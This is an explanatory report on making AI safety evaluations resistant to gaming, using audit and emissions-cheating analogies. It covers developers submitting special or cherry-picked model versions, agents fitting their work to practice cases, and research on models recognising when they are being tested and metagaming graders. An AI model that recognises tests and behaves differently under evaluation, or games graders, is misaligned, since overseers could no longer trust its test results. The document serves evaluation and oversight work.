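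Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and a bribe as well. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time auditors might have found ways around the new rules.

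In both systems, factories scheduled the audits in advance and could have run their filters harder or their boilers more gently that day. Even honest auditors would then have reported measurements that made the factories look cleaner than usual. The unannounced back-checks could reveal this.

Random assignment and back-checks would both be useful in AI testing. A public body could keep a list of qualified testers, assign one to each model at random, and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. It could then ask a second tester to repeat a random fifth of the first one's cases on the same version of the model. This should be easier than rechecking a factory chimney, because a tester can save the exact prompts and run them many times. But the second tester needs access to that version, which a developer that updates its product every week may no longer offer.

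Back-checks catch false results but not badly designed tests. If the original tester chose unrepresentative cases, a second tester who reran them would probably get the same misleading score. Gujarat had an agreed way to measure particles and a legal limit to compare them with, but chatbot testers still disagree about what counts as flattery.

Gujarat's system also relied on a court order that made audits compulsory and on dozens of firms that could do roughly the same job. American developers take part in government testing voluntarily, and few outside groups can run a difficult test of an AI agent. With so few testers to choose from, assigning them at random would not achieve much. There is also no evidence that AI testers falsify results as the Gujarat auditors did. The more likely problem is that a tester who depends on a developer for future access will choose a gentler test or write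 a gentler summary.

### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. A German certification company, TÜV Rheinland, had assessed PIP's quality system for years, as European law required. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, and staff hid the industrial silicone and its purchase records before the inspectors arrived.

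French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. A court later sent the company's founder to prison. In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that the old rules had not generally required certification companies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had required them to act on evidence that a device might break the rules.

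By then the European Commission had responded. In September 2013 it recommended that certification companies make unannounced audits at least once every three years, and more often for risky devices or manufacturers with a poor record. Each audit was to last at least a day and involve at least two auditors, who should test a recently made device and check it against the approved design. Where auditors would need a visa, the manufacturer was to supply an invitation with the dates left blank. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made surprise audits a legal duty but reduced the minimum frequency to once every five years.

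The case shows that a company can pass repeated inspections when the inspectors see only what it has prepared for them. An auditor could have detected the fraud without searching the factory, by taking a finished implant off the shelf and analysing its filling. A single case can't show how common such staging is, or prove that a surprise visit would have caught this fraud.

An AI tester can do the equivalent by testing the model that customers use, instead of relying on a special copy or the developer's description. But a developer can change a hosted model between the test and the sale, whereas an implant stays the same after it leaves the factory. The tester may therefore need to repeat the check many times, while one check of an implant could be enough.

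### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that detected the official laboratory test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the run. It could do this because regulators had published the test's driving pattern, and a car on laboratory rollers needs little steering. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides.

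Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by attaching portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted many times the legal limit, while the third generally stayed within it. After further tests by regulators, the EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015 of using software to cheat. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

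The EPA announced within days that it would add tests in conditions drivers might normally encounter, and declined to tell manufacturers what the tests would be. The European Union added a compulsory road test to its laboratory test, for new models in 2017 and for all new cars in 2019. The car is driven for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, in the countryside and on motorways while portable equipment measures its emissions. The weather and traffic vary, so software can't recognise the test by looking for one fixed driving pattern. The rules still limit the route and conditions, so a manufacturer could in principle design a car that is clean only within those limits.

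A surprise laboratory test would not have exposed Volkswagen, because its software detected the test conditions. Surprise evaluations would likewise not expose an AI model that recognises artificial prompts. The obvious equivalent of a road test is to test the model on cases from real conversations.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to detect the emissions test, whereas a language model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without its developer intending it. A difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use therefore doesn't prove that the developer cheated. Investigators could eventually find Volkswagen's instructions in the car's software, but a model's weights contain no such readable list of conditions.

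### Surprise inspections of foreign drug factories

Drug factories in the US usually get no warning of an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but factories abroad often do. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2019 that factories abroad could get up to 12 weeks' notice, and that inspectors sometimes relied on translators supplied by the factory.

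In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, building on a pilot programme in India and China. The agency said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though the foreign factories had more time to prepare. That is a good reason to inspect foreign factories more closely, but it doesn't measure the effect of notice, because foreign and domestic factories differ in many other ways. A better comparison would randomly assign similar foreign factories to announced or unannounced visits, as the Danish researchers did with hospitals, but with the usual penalties in force.

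The dispute is largely about whether the policy is practical. Inspectors need visas, interpreters and someone to let them in, and the factory may not be making the drug they came to see when they arrive. A wasted trip also takes time that the agency could spend on other factories. But 12 weeks' notice is long enough to rewrite records, so giving only enough notice to arrange travel and entry would remove much of the problem even where complete surprise is impossible.

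Most of these obstacles disappear when a tester can reach an AI product over the internet. A tester in London can question an American chatbot without a visa and hire its own translator for a Hindi conversation. The obstacles return if the tester needs to see training records, internal safety systems or an unreleased model. That requires entry to the company, which a foreign government may have no right to demand.

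### Publishing the bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve is moving towards telling banks more in advance about how it tests them. Every year it estimates how much the largest American banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps determine how much capital they must hold. The Fed has long published the scenario for each test but kept secret important details of the models that calculate the losses. Banks complained that their requirements jumped from year to year for reasons they couldn't examine, and their trade associations sued in December 2024.

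In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress-test models and to invite comments on the models and scenarios before using them. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. He and other critics worry that banks will learn which assets the models treat as safe and buy more of them without becoming safer. If every bank does this, they may end up with the same weaknesses. Supporters reply that outsiders can find errors in a published model, and that a bank should be able to see how a regulator calculated a legal requirement.

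The proposal would protect against last-minute preparation by basing the test on what banks owned on 30 September, before the Fed published the scenarios, instead of on 31 December. A bank could still shape its holdings around the models over several years, but it couldn't change them after seeing that year's scenarios. In February 2026 the Fed finalized the scenarios for that year's test and kept banks' existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models.

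The scenario in a bank stress test corresponds to the cases in an AI evaluation, and the model that calculates losses corresponds to the grader. Publishing an AI grader would let outsiders find its mistakes, such as a tendency to mark polite but dangerous advice as safe. It would also let a developer train its model to score well with that grader. Freezing the model version before revealing the cases, as the Fed proposes to do with banks' holdings, would keep the developer from training on those cases before the test, but the developer could still have trained against a grader it had known for years.

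The banks' case for openness is strong partly because their test results are binding. A developer that risks only some bad publicity from a voluntary test has a weaker claim to see every detail in advance. If governments start using AI tests to block releases, developers will have much better grounds for demanding the grading rules, and testers will have to rely more on fresh test cases to protect against gaming.

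## Stopping a developer from preparing for the test

Fresh test cases block only one kind of preparation. A developer can also send the tester a specially tuned version, try many versions and report only the luckiest result, change the product after the test, or treat the tester's account differently from a customer's. Meta entered a special version in a public chatbot ranking and privately tested many others there. There is a dispute over whether one developer switched versions after testing, and there seems to be no public case of a developer singling out a safety tester's account.

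Most of this evidence comes from tests of quality, where a high rank is good advertising. The same tricks would work on a safety test, though that doesn't mean anyone has used them that way.

### A special version for the test

LMArena, once called Chatbot Arena and now Arena, ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better response. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its LMArena entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a different version of Maverick from the one people could download.

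In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, and The Decoder (2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version. It came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

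Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat. According to the news report that quoted this reply, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules.

Meta and LMArena therefore agree that the entry was a special version. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said it was "simply not true" that Meta had also trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, also said the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little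 bit". But LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

This case was easy to check because the entry had "Experimental" in its name and anyone could download the released model and compare. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders have to trust the developer that the tested and released versions are the same. Arena (2026), the site's policy of 30 April, requires developers to confirm this in writing if they want a score shortly before public release. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest the model. The policy of the previous September, LMArena (2025), included neither this pre-release option nor the written confirmation.

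The new policy doesn't specify how Arena would detect a difference. It also lets the developer choose a system prompt for its entry and doesn't require that customers get the same one. A safety tester should ask for a written promise that covers the system prompt and filters as well as the model, then check that the released product complies.

### The best of many tries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 private variants on LMArena in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March. Developers could see their private scores and publish only the one they liked best.

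Every score includes some random error. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and their scores have the same standard error. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard errors above the variants' true level. A developer that entered only one variant would have about a 2% chance of scoring that high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering the same model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much error, the best of 27 equal variants would score about 21 points too high. A 21-point lead on Arena's scale means winning about 53% of contests instead of 50%, which is a small advantage but enough to pass several competitors.

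Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but noise is also why a developer gains by keeping the higher score. Arena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger, because the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores vary. The paper also gives conflicting results for the simulation. In one passage ten variants add about 100 points, and in another 20 variants add about 50. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best score among 50 equally good variants should be about 2.25 standard errors too high, so Arena's estimate implies a standard error of about five points, which is plausible for scores based on more votes. Luck probably adds ten or twenty points rather than a hundred.

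Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, an AI company with models in the ranking, and Arena is defending its own product. Arena says that its rules on private testing have been public since March 2024, that any developer may test models privately as far as capacity allows, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025.

Arena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. If the variants really differ, the top scorer probably is better on average, and the part of its lead that comes from that difference will appear again in a second test. But "better" here means more popular with voters, and the GPT-4o trial showed that popularity can badly mislead a developer.

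A developer that can take a safety test repeatedly can pass it without making its product safer. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.6% has about a 5% chance of getting through 500 random cases without a failure. If the developer tests 27 equally unsafe versions, each on its own 500 cases, there is a 75% chance that at least one will have no failures.

The advantage is smaller when every variant answers the same questions, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. In examples from *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders don't know how many hidden variants there are or how similar they are, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each level of similarity, how many there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. On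 another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, they found that the lead was too small to be significant in 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models, even if the developer had tested only one version.

A lucky score usually falls on a retest, so a tester should retest the chosen version on new cases and report only the new result. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Waiting for these votes removes the luck only if the final score excludes the earlier ones. If Arena pooled 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the lucky excess would remain.

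Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including scores for variants that are never released, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. A safety tester can do something similar by logging each run before it starts, so that nobody can omit a bad result unnoticed.

### Fitting the known cases

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on conversations from LMArena. When they raised the share of these conversations in the training data from zero to 70%, without increasing the total amount of training, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena objects that the result doesn't carry over to its own ranking because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI. Even so, the experiment shows that training on material similar to a test can double the score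 on that test, though it doesn't show that any company has done this to climb Arena's ranking.

Developers have more reason to tune for a test if it has a published pass mark. xAI's safety framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold didn't apply to it, and that it later released another model that scored 49%. One score just below a limit is not evidence of tuning, but the Gujarat auditors' readings were suspicious because so many clustered just below the limit.

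The best way to detect fitting is to compare results on known and hidden cases. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or making a database faster. The agent gets some cases to try its work on, and a separate program then scores the finished work on hidden cases. On the 21 tasks with scores for both sets, every model did better on the provided cases, by 18 points on average. Of the eleven models whose gaps the paper plots, ten had a gap of 10 to 22 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35. Ranking the fourteen tested models on the provided cases instead of the hidden ones would have moved Argon from eighth place to fifth.

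In one task, Argon rebuilt two example machine parts perfectly from their drawings, then scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two similar parts it hadn't seen. In another, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up an interpreter, which is software that runs other programs, but it sped up the practice programs instead. Both agents fitted their work to the practice cases during the tasks, so these results are not evidence that Google or OpenAI trained its models on the test.

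The gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone intended to cheat. Agents tried to get a score without doing the intended work in only 38 of 2,912 runs. Some hidden cases were different by design. Two tasks, for example, tested the work on machines or regions missing from the provided data, and had gaps of 67 to 70 points. Without those two, the average gap falls from 18 points to 12. Anyone who keeps adjusting a solution until it does well on a particular set of cases will also end up fitting some of that set's quirks. When Cole and colleagues asked the models to forecast their scores, the models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points.

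Cole and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that models may learn this habit from training that rewards passing visible tests. A safety team that spends months adjusting a filter against a published set of dangerous questions could produce a similar gap without intending to mislead anyone.

To measure fitting properly, a tester has to draw the known and hidden cases from the same pool. In the nine OWE-Bench tasks where both sets were drawn the same way, the average gap between their scores was 10.6 points, and in five of these tasks it was at most 3.1. A safety tester could draw 2,000 conversations at random, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. If the product later does much better on the published half, the developer has fitted it to those cases, intentionally or not.

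The secret half stays secret only until the tester first uses it, because the developer of a hosted model can read whatever the tester sends. Even a developer that sees only the scores can submit version after version and keep the changes that raise them. The tester should therefore treat each set as public after using it. Drawing several sets from the pool at the start keeps later results comparable with earlier ones.

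### Testing one version and selling another

Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models that reasons for longer before answering. Google updated it on 12 February 2026, and the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to carry out evaluations when an update materially increases performance. The Midas Project, the watchdog group whose work Gallagher reports on, asked Google whether it had published any.

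Google's spokesperson said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations and that these had cleared the update for launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with its own safety document. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

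The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, and this account of Google's replies comes from Google's critics. Longer reasoning can raise a puzzle score considerably without changing the weights. But even if Google is right about the weights, customers were using a combination of model and mode that performed very differently from Gemini 3 Pro, so evaluating Gemini 3 Pro alone would not have been enough. The additional evaluations are a better answer, but outsiders can't judge them without seeing the results.

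Recording a version identifier would settle most disputes of this kind. The usual choice is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different code. The developer would compute one hash for the weights and another for everything around them, including the system prompt, filters and reasoning settings. The tester would print both hashes in its report, and the developer would publish the hashes of the version it currently sells. A product name isn't enough because it can stay the same when the system changes, as ChatGPT's did when OpenAI rewrote its system prompt overnight.

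A hash shows whether two files are identical, but not which file the developer is using to answer a particular customer. To find that out, someone has to inspect the servers or compare the answers the customer gets with the tested model's answers.

### Giving the examiner a different model

Volkswagen's software had to infer that it was being tested, but the developer of a hosted chatbot can see which account sent each message and route the examiner's messages to a safer model.

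Research on detecting such switches has mostly concerned companies that host other developers' models and might save money by running a cheaper one. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers statistically different from those of the weights Meta had published. A host can cause such a difference by compressing a model to save money, without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that detection methods using only the text of the answers do poorly when the substitution is subtle or the host adapts to the test. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word works better, but many services don't reveal them.

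A tester who sees only the text of a model's answers can ask the same short question many times through two accounts and compare how often each answer appears. Suppose that, when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, one model outputs "7" 40% of the time and another does so 55% of the time. About 170 requests through each account would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester would need about 23,500 cases per account to have the same chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. Checking whether two accounts get the same model therefore takes far fewer requests than checking whether they get equally safe answers.

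This check can also raise false alarms, because developers often try out new versions on a small share of their users. The examiner should first measure how much results differ between ordinary accounts. The check will miss a developer that switches models only when the examiner asks something risky, so the examiner also has to send the safety test cases through ordinary accounts. Those accounts should not share anything that would identify the examiner, such as a payment card or network address, and the examiner should use them to send ordinary messages as well as test cases.

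### A procedure for the tester

The following procedure covers all of these kinds of preparation, provided that the tester has the right to use ordinary accounts.

1. Before contacting the developer, draw a large pool of cases and divide it at random into batches. Send only one new batch in each round of testing, and treat it as public afterwards.
2. Have the developer choose one version and state in writing that customers will get it. Record its identifiers, and log every official run, including abandoned ones.
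3. Run the first batch through the access that the developer has arranged.
4. After release, pick a week at random. During that week, send the first batch and a new one through both the examiner's account and ordinary accounts. Use the same grader throughout, and don't tell it which account a response came from.
5. Compare the results using a statistical test and a threshold chosen before the first run.

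If both sets contain the same number of cases, failures are rare, and there is no real difference between the sets, each failure is equally likely to turn up in either one, like a coin landing heads or tails. Suppose the tester sends 10,000 new cases through the examiner's account and another 10,000 through ordinary accounts, and finds 10 failures in the first set and 26 in the second. The chance of getting at least 26 heads in 36 tosses is about 0.6%, which is below a threshold of 1%. With 18 failures in the second set, the corresponding chance would be 9%, and the tester couldn't rule out luck.

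When the two accounts receive the same cases, as in step 4, the tester should count only the cases that failed through one account and passed through the other, then apply the same coin-toss calculation. A tester who compares 20 kinds of failure needs a stricter threshold for each, because using a 1% threshold for each would give about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

The pattern of results helps identify the cause. If ordinary accounts get more failures than the examiner's account on the same cases in the same week, the ordinary accounts are probably getting a different version, system prompt or filter. If the new batch produces more failures than the old one through the same accounts, the developer has probably fitted the product to the old batch. If neither difference appears but both kinds of account do worse than in the official test, the product has probably changed since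 then, and the recorded identifiers should show whether the change was to the weights or to another part of the product.

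## Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Using ordinary accounts stops a developer from singling out the examiner, but the model may still recognise the test cases. Testers can measure this by asking a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or training a probe, a simple classifier that works on the numbers the model computes internally.

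### Asking a model to sort transcripts

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) introduced the first benchmark for whether models can recognise a test. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to judge which were tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

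*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is an updated benchmark of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or a live product. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors. All 12 models were released by March 2026, so current ones can probably do better still.

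The score depends heavily on how the tester words the question. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked whether the motive was to get a practical task done or to measure performance, but more than 89% when asked whether the transcripts came from a benchmark. Both answers are defensible, because fixing a real software bug is a practical task even when it is part of a benchmark. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose questions separately for each model, which raised AUROC by up to 0.08.

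The AUROC also depends on which model produced the real conversations. Li and colleagues had six models judge coding sessions generated by each of the six, and all of them rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. Which model generated a session explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, mostly because of its writing style. With the same tests and the same judge, a tester who collected real sessions mainly from Claude would therefore get a higher AUROC than one who collected them from GPT models. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same family as the model being tested.

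Some of the labels are doubtful. The "real use" group includes 20 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming, and both groups include prompts from a public benchmark, Real Toxicity Prompts. A model that calls these "real use" transcripts tests is marked wrong, though it is arguably right. They are a small part of the collection, so the effect on the scores is probably modest.

Li and colleagues treat a model's score as an upper bound on how well it spots tests unprompted, because they reason that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it without being asked. Mentioning evaluation in the question may also make the model more suspicious, although this doesn't change AUROC if it raises the scores of tests and real conversations equally. But the bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked, and if the questions bring out its full ability. Better questions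 raised some scores by 0.08, so a score from any one set of questions could be too low.

### Tests compared with ChatGPT traffic

Williams and colleagues compared common tests with real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in both, and a separate instance of GPT-5.2 classified the transcripts. The capability tests covered mathematics, research questions and software tasks. The alignment tests checked for scheming (covertly pursuing aims that nobody gave the model) and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the intended work).

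The classifier labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the ChatGPT conversations. When a classifier gives only a yes-or-no verdict, its AUROC is the average of the share of tests it labels as tests and the share of real conversations it labels as real. Here that is about 0.97, which is higher than any score in *EvalDetectBench*, probably because many of Li and colleagues' real transcripts are coding sessions, which look more like tests than everyday chats do.

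The team also used models to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for verbalised awareness and metagaming. Verbalised awareness is an explicit statement by the model that it is being tested. Metagaming is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the response, such as working out what a hidden grader will accept, even if the model never mentions a test.

| | Real ChatGPT use | Capability tests | Alignment tests |
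|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Verbalised awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | None found, as expected | 1.2–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% or more | 61.9–76.0% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every alignment test when asked, but it mentioned being tested in its reasoning for at most about a quarter of them. A tester who relied on these mentions would have missed most of the tests the model could recognise.

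The 5.38% are false alarms. Many seem to involve students asking for help with assignments, or users seeing what the model can do. If a model took more care whenever a conversation looked like a test, it would do so in about one real conversation in 19.

### Format and purpose

A model can sort transcripts correctly without working out what they are for. Williams and colleagues read the classifier's reasoning and found that it relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py.

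To separate format from purpose, a tester needs four kinds of prompt: tests and real requests, each written either like a benchmark or like casual chat. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ran 32 open models on 5,733 such prompts. The best model had an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.714 for the best of 37 models in an earlier experiment on ordinary transcripts. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both close to the 0.5 expected from chance. These two models labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test, including the real requests.

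These models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may rely less on format. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, and its reasoning suggests that it still relies a good deal on format, but Williams and colleagues did not test it on a set that separated format from purpose.

A test is still flawed if models recognise it only by its format, but knowing whether the format or the content reveals the test tells the tester what to change. A tester can reword an exam question as a casual request in a minute, but a scenario whose whole plot reveals that it is a test needs a new plot. Rewording has unpredictable effects, though. Nayan and colleagues had a model paraphrase questions that ask whether a given prompt comes from testing or from deployment. Even the mildest paraphrases significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models, while other models improved.

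### When the reasoning doesn't mention a test

Developers often report verbalised awareness because they can measure it by searching the reasoning a model has already written. It is a lower bound on recognition, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. How often models mention tests also depends on their training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite Apollo Research's finding that models without a reasoning mode mention being tested less than 1% of the time.

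Probes avoid the need for the model to write anything. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer, they took the difference between the two sets of activations and averaged it over the pairs:

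direction = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "evaluator")

They then scaled the direction to length 1 and scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed that way:

score = activations for the new prompt · direction

A high score means the prompt resembles real use, and a low score means it resembles a test. In all six open models studied, the best layer separated real WildChat conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7. Reporting only the best layer makes the probe look better than it is, as reporting only the best of 27 variants does for a chatbot, and some layers of the Olmo models scored below 0.5. But a random direction did not separate the two groups in the same way, so chance alone does not explain the result.

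The same models almost never mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 responses from each model to MASK questions and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. Questions with higher probe scores were not reliably more likely to draw a remark about testing. The correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was weaker than for a random direction.

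The low correlation is not very informative, because the models rarely verbalised any awareness of being tested. Nemotron, for example, did so in only about 5 of 3,000 responses. Heidari and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations of four of the models while they were writing. In three of them, pushing towards the "evaluator" side made the model mention being tested more often. The direction is therefore related in some way to recognising tests, even though it doesn't predict when a model will mention one.

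Probes can also detect a prompt's format rather than its purpose. WildChat conversations and MASK questions differ in style as well as in origin, so a probe that separates them may be detecting the style. Nayan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Devbunova, which found that ordinary probes mostly do this, but that training on prompts in which format and purpose vary independently recovers a real signal of purpose. In one of Nayan and colleagues' own experiments, rewriting the prompts cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe on its activations kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, they had trained the probe on other questions from the same dataset, so it could have learned a difference between the two groups that survives rewriting but has little to do with testing.

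Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. A model's skill at sorting ordinary transcripts was unrelated to its score on the four-way set or to how well a probe worked on that model. A single "awareness score" therefore means little unless the tester says how they measured it.

Most outside testers can't use probes on commercial models because only the developer has the activations. They can still ask a hosted model to sort transcripts.

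### Replaying real conversations and imitating tools

The most direct way to make a test realistic is to build it from real use. When GPT-5.2 replayed its own ChatGPT conversations, all three of Williams and colleagues' measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real traffic. For classification, this means that at most about 14% of replays were labelled as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of ordinary test transcripts.

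This was an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that it had written itself. Before a release, a developer has only the old model's conversations, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style survived even when another model rewrote the last nine messages. Some evidence, from one measure and one pair of models, suggests that replays still work in that situation. When GPT-5.4 replayed conversations from GPT-5.2, the predicted rate at which its reasoning would mention being evaluated was 2.7 in every 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 2.2.

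Agents are harder to replay because their tools may have changed since, and an unreleased model that acted on live systems might leak data or damage something during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. It could consult:

- the original session, so that a repeated command got its original result
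- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool responses from other sessions
- read-only versions of network services.

Another model based on GPT-5.4 checked the realism. It saw the start of a session and two possible endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Random guessing would pick the simulated ending 50% of the time. The model picked it 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four.

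That is close to the ideal, but a result near 50% can also mean that the judge is poor at spotting differences. The team tried to guard against this by alternately improving the judge's and the simulator's instructions over eight rounds. A newer or differently trained model might still notice something that GPT-5.4 missed. The team also used only sessions for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code, which outsiders will seldom have.

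### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Real conversations rarely contain a chance to sabotage a project or copy a model's weights, so testers have to invent such situations. In Petri, a common tool for this, an "auditor" model makes up a scenario and then plays the user and the tools. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds criticism before each of the auditor's moves. In the main version, the auditor drafts four possible moves. An instance of the model being tested criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. After two rounds of this, the tested model compares the drafts in pairs and picks the most realistic one for the auditor to use.

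Afterwards, the tested model saw the complete audit next to a real conversation and judged which was more realistic. The table shows how often it chose the audit. Again, 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

| Model tested | Ordinary audit | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

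The audits became more realistic for all four models, but each model could still pick out most of them. These figures can't be compared with the 49.5% for simulated tools. In that test the judge compared two endings of the same real session, while here it compared an invented scenario with an unrelated conversation. All the comparisons drew on the same 20 real conversations from WildChat, so the percentages are less certain than you would expect from roughly 150 audits per model.

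A model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognise the test. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned being tested, even in ordinary audits, but when asked to compare conversations, it identified the real one 99% of the time. Some mentions may have been hidden because OpenAI shows only part of the model's reasoning.

The extra realism takes a lot of computing. With a similar amount, the auditor could take 235 turns per audit instead of 30. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried these longer audits, which uncovered more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. With Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch of the long audits was chosen over a real conversation 18% of the time, compared with 28% for criticism and revision on the same scenarios.

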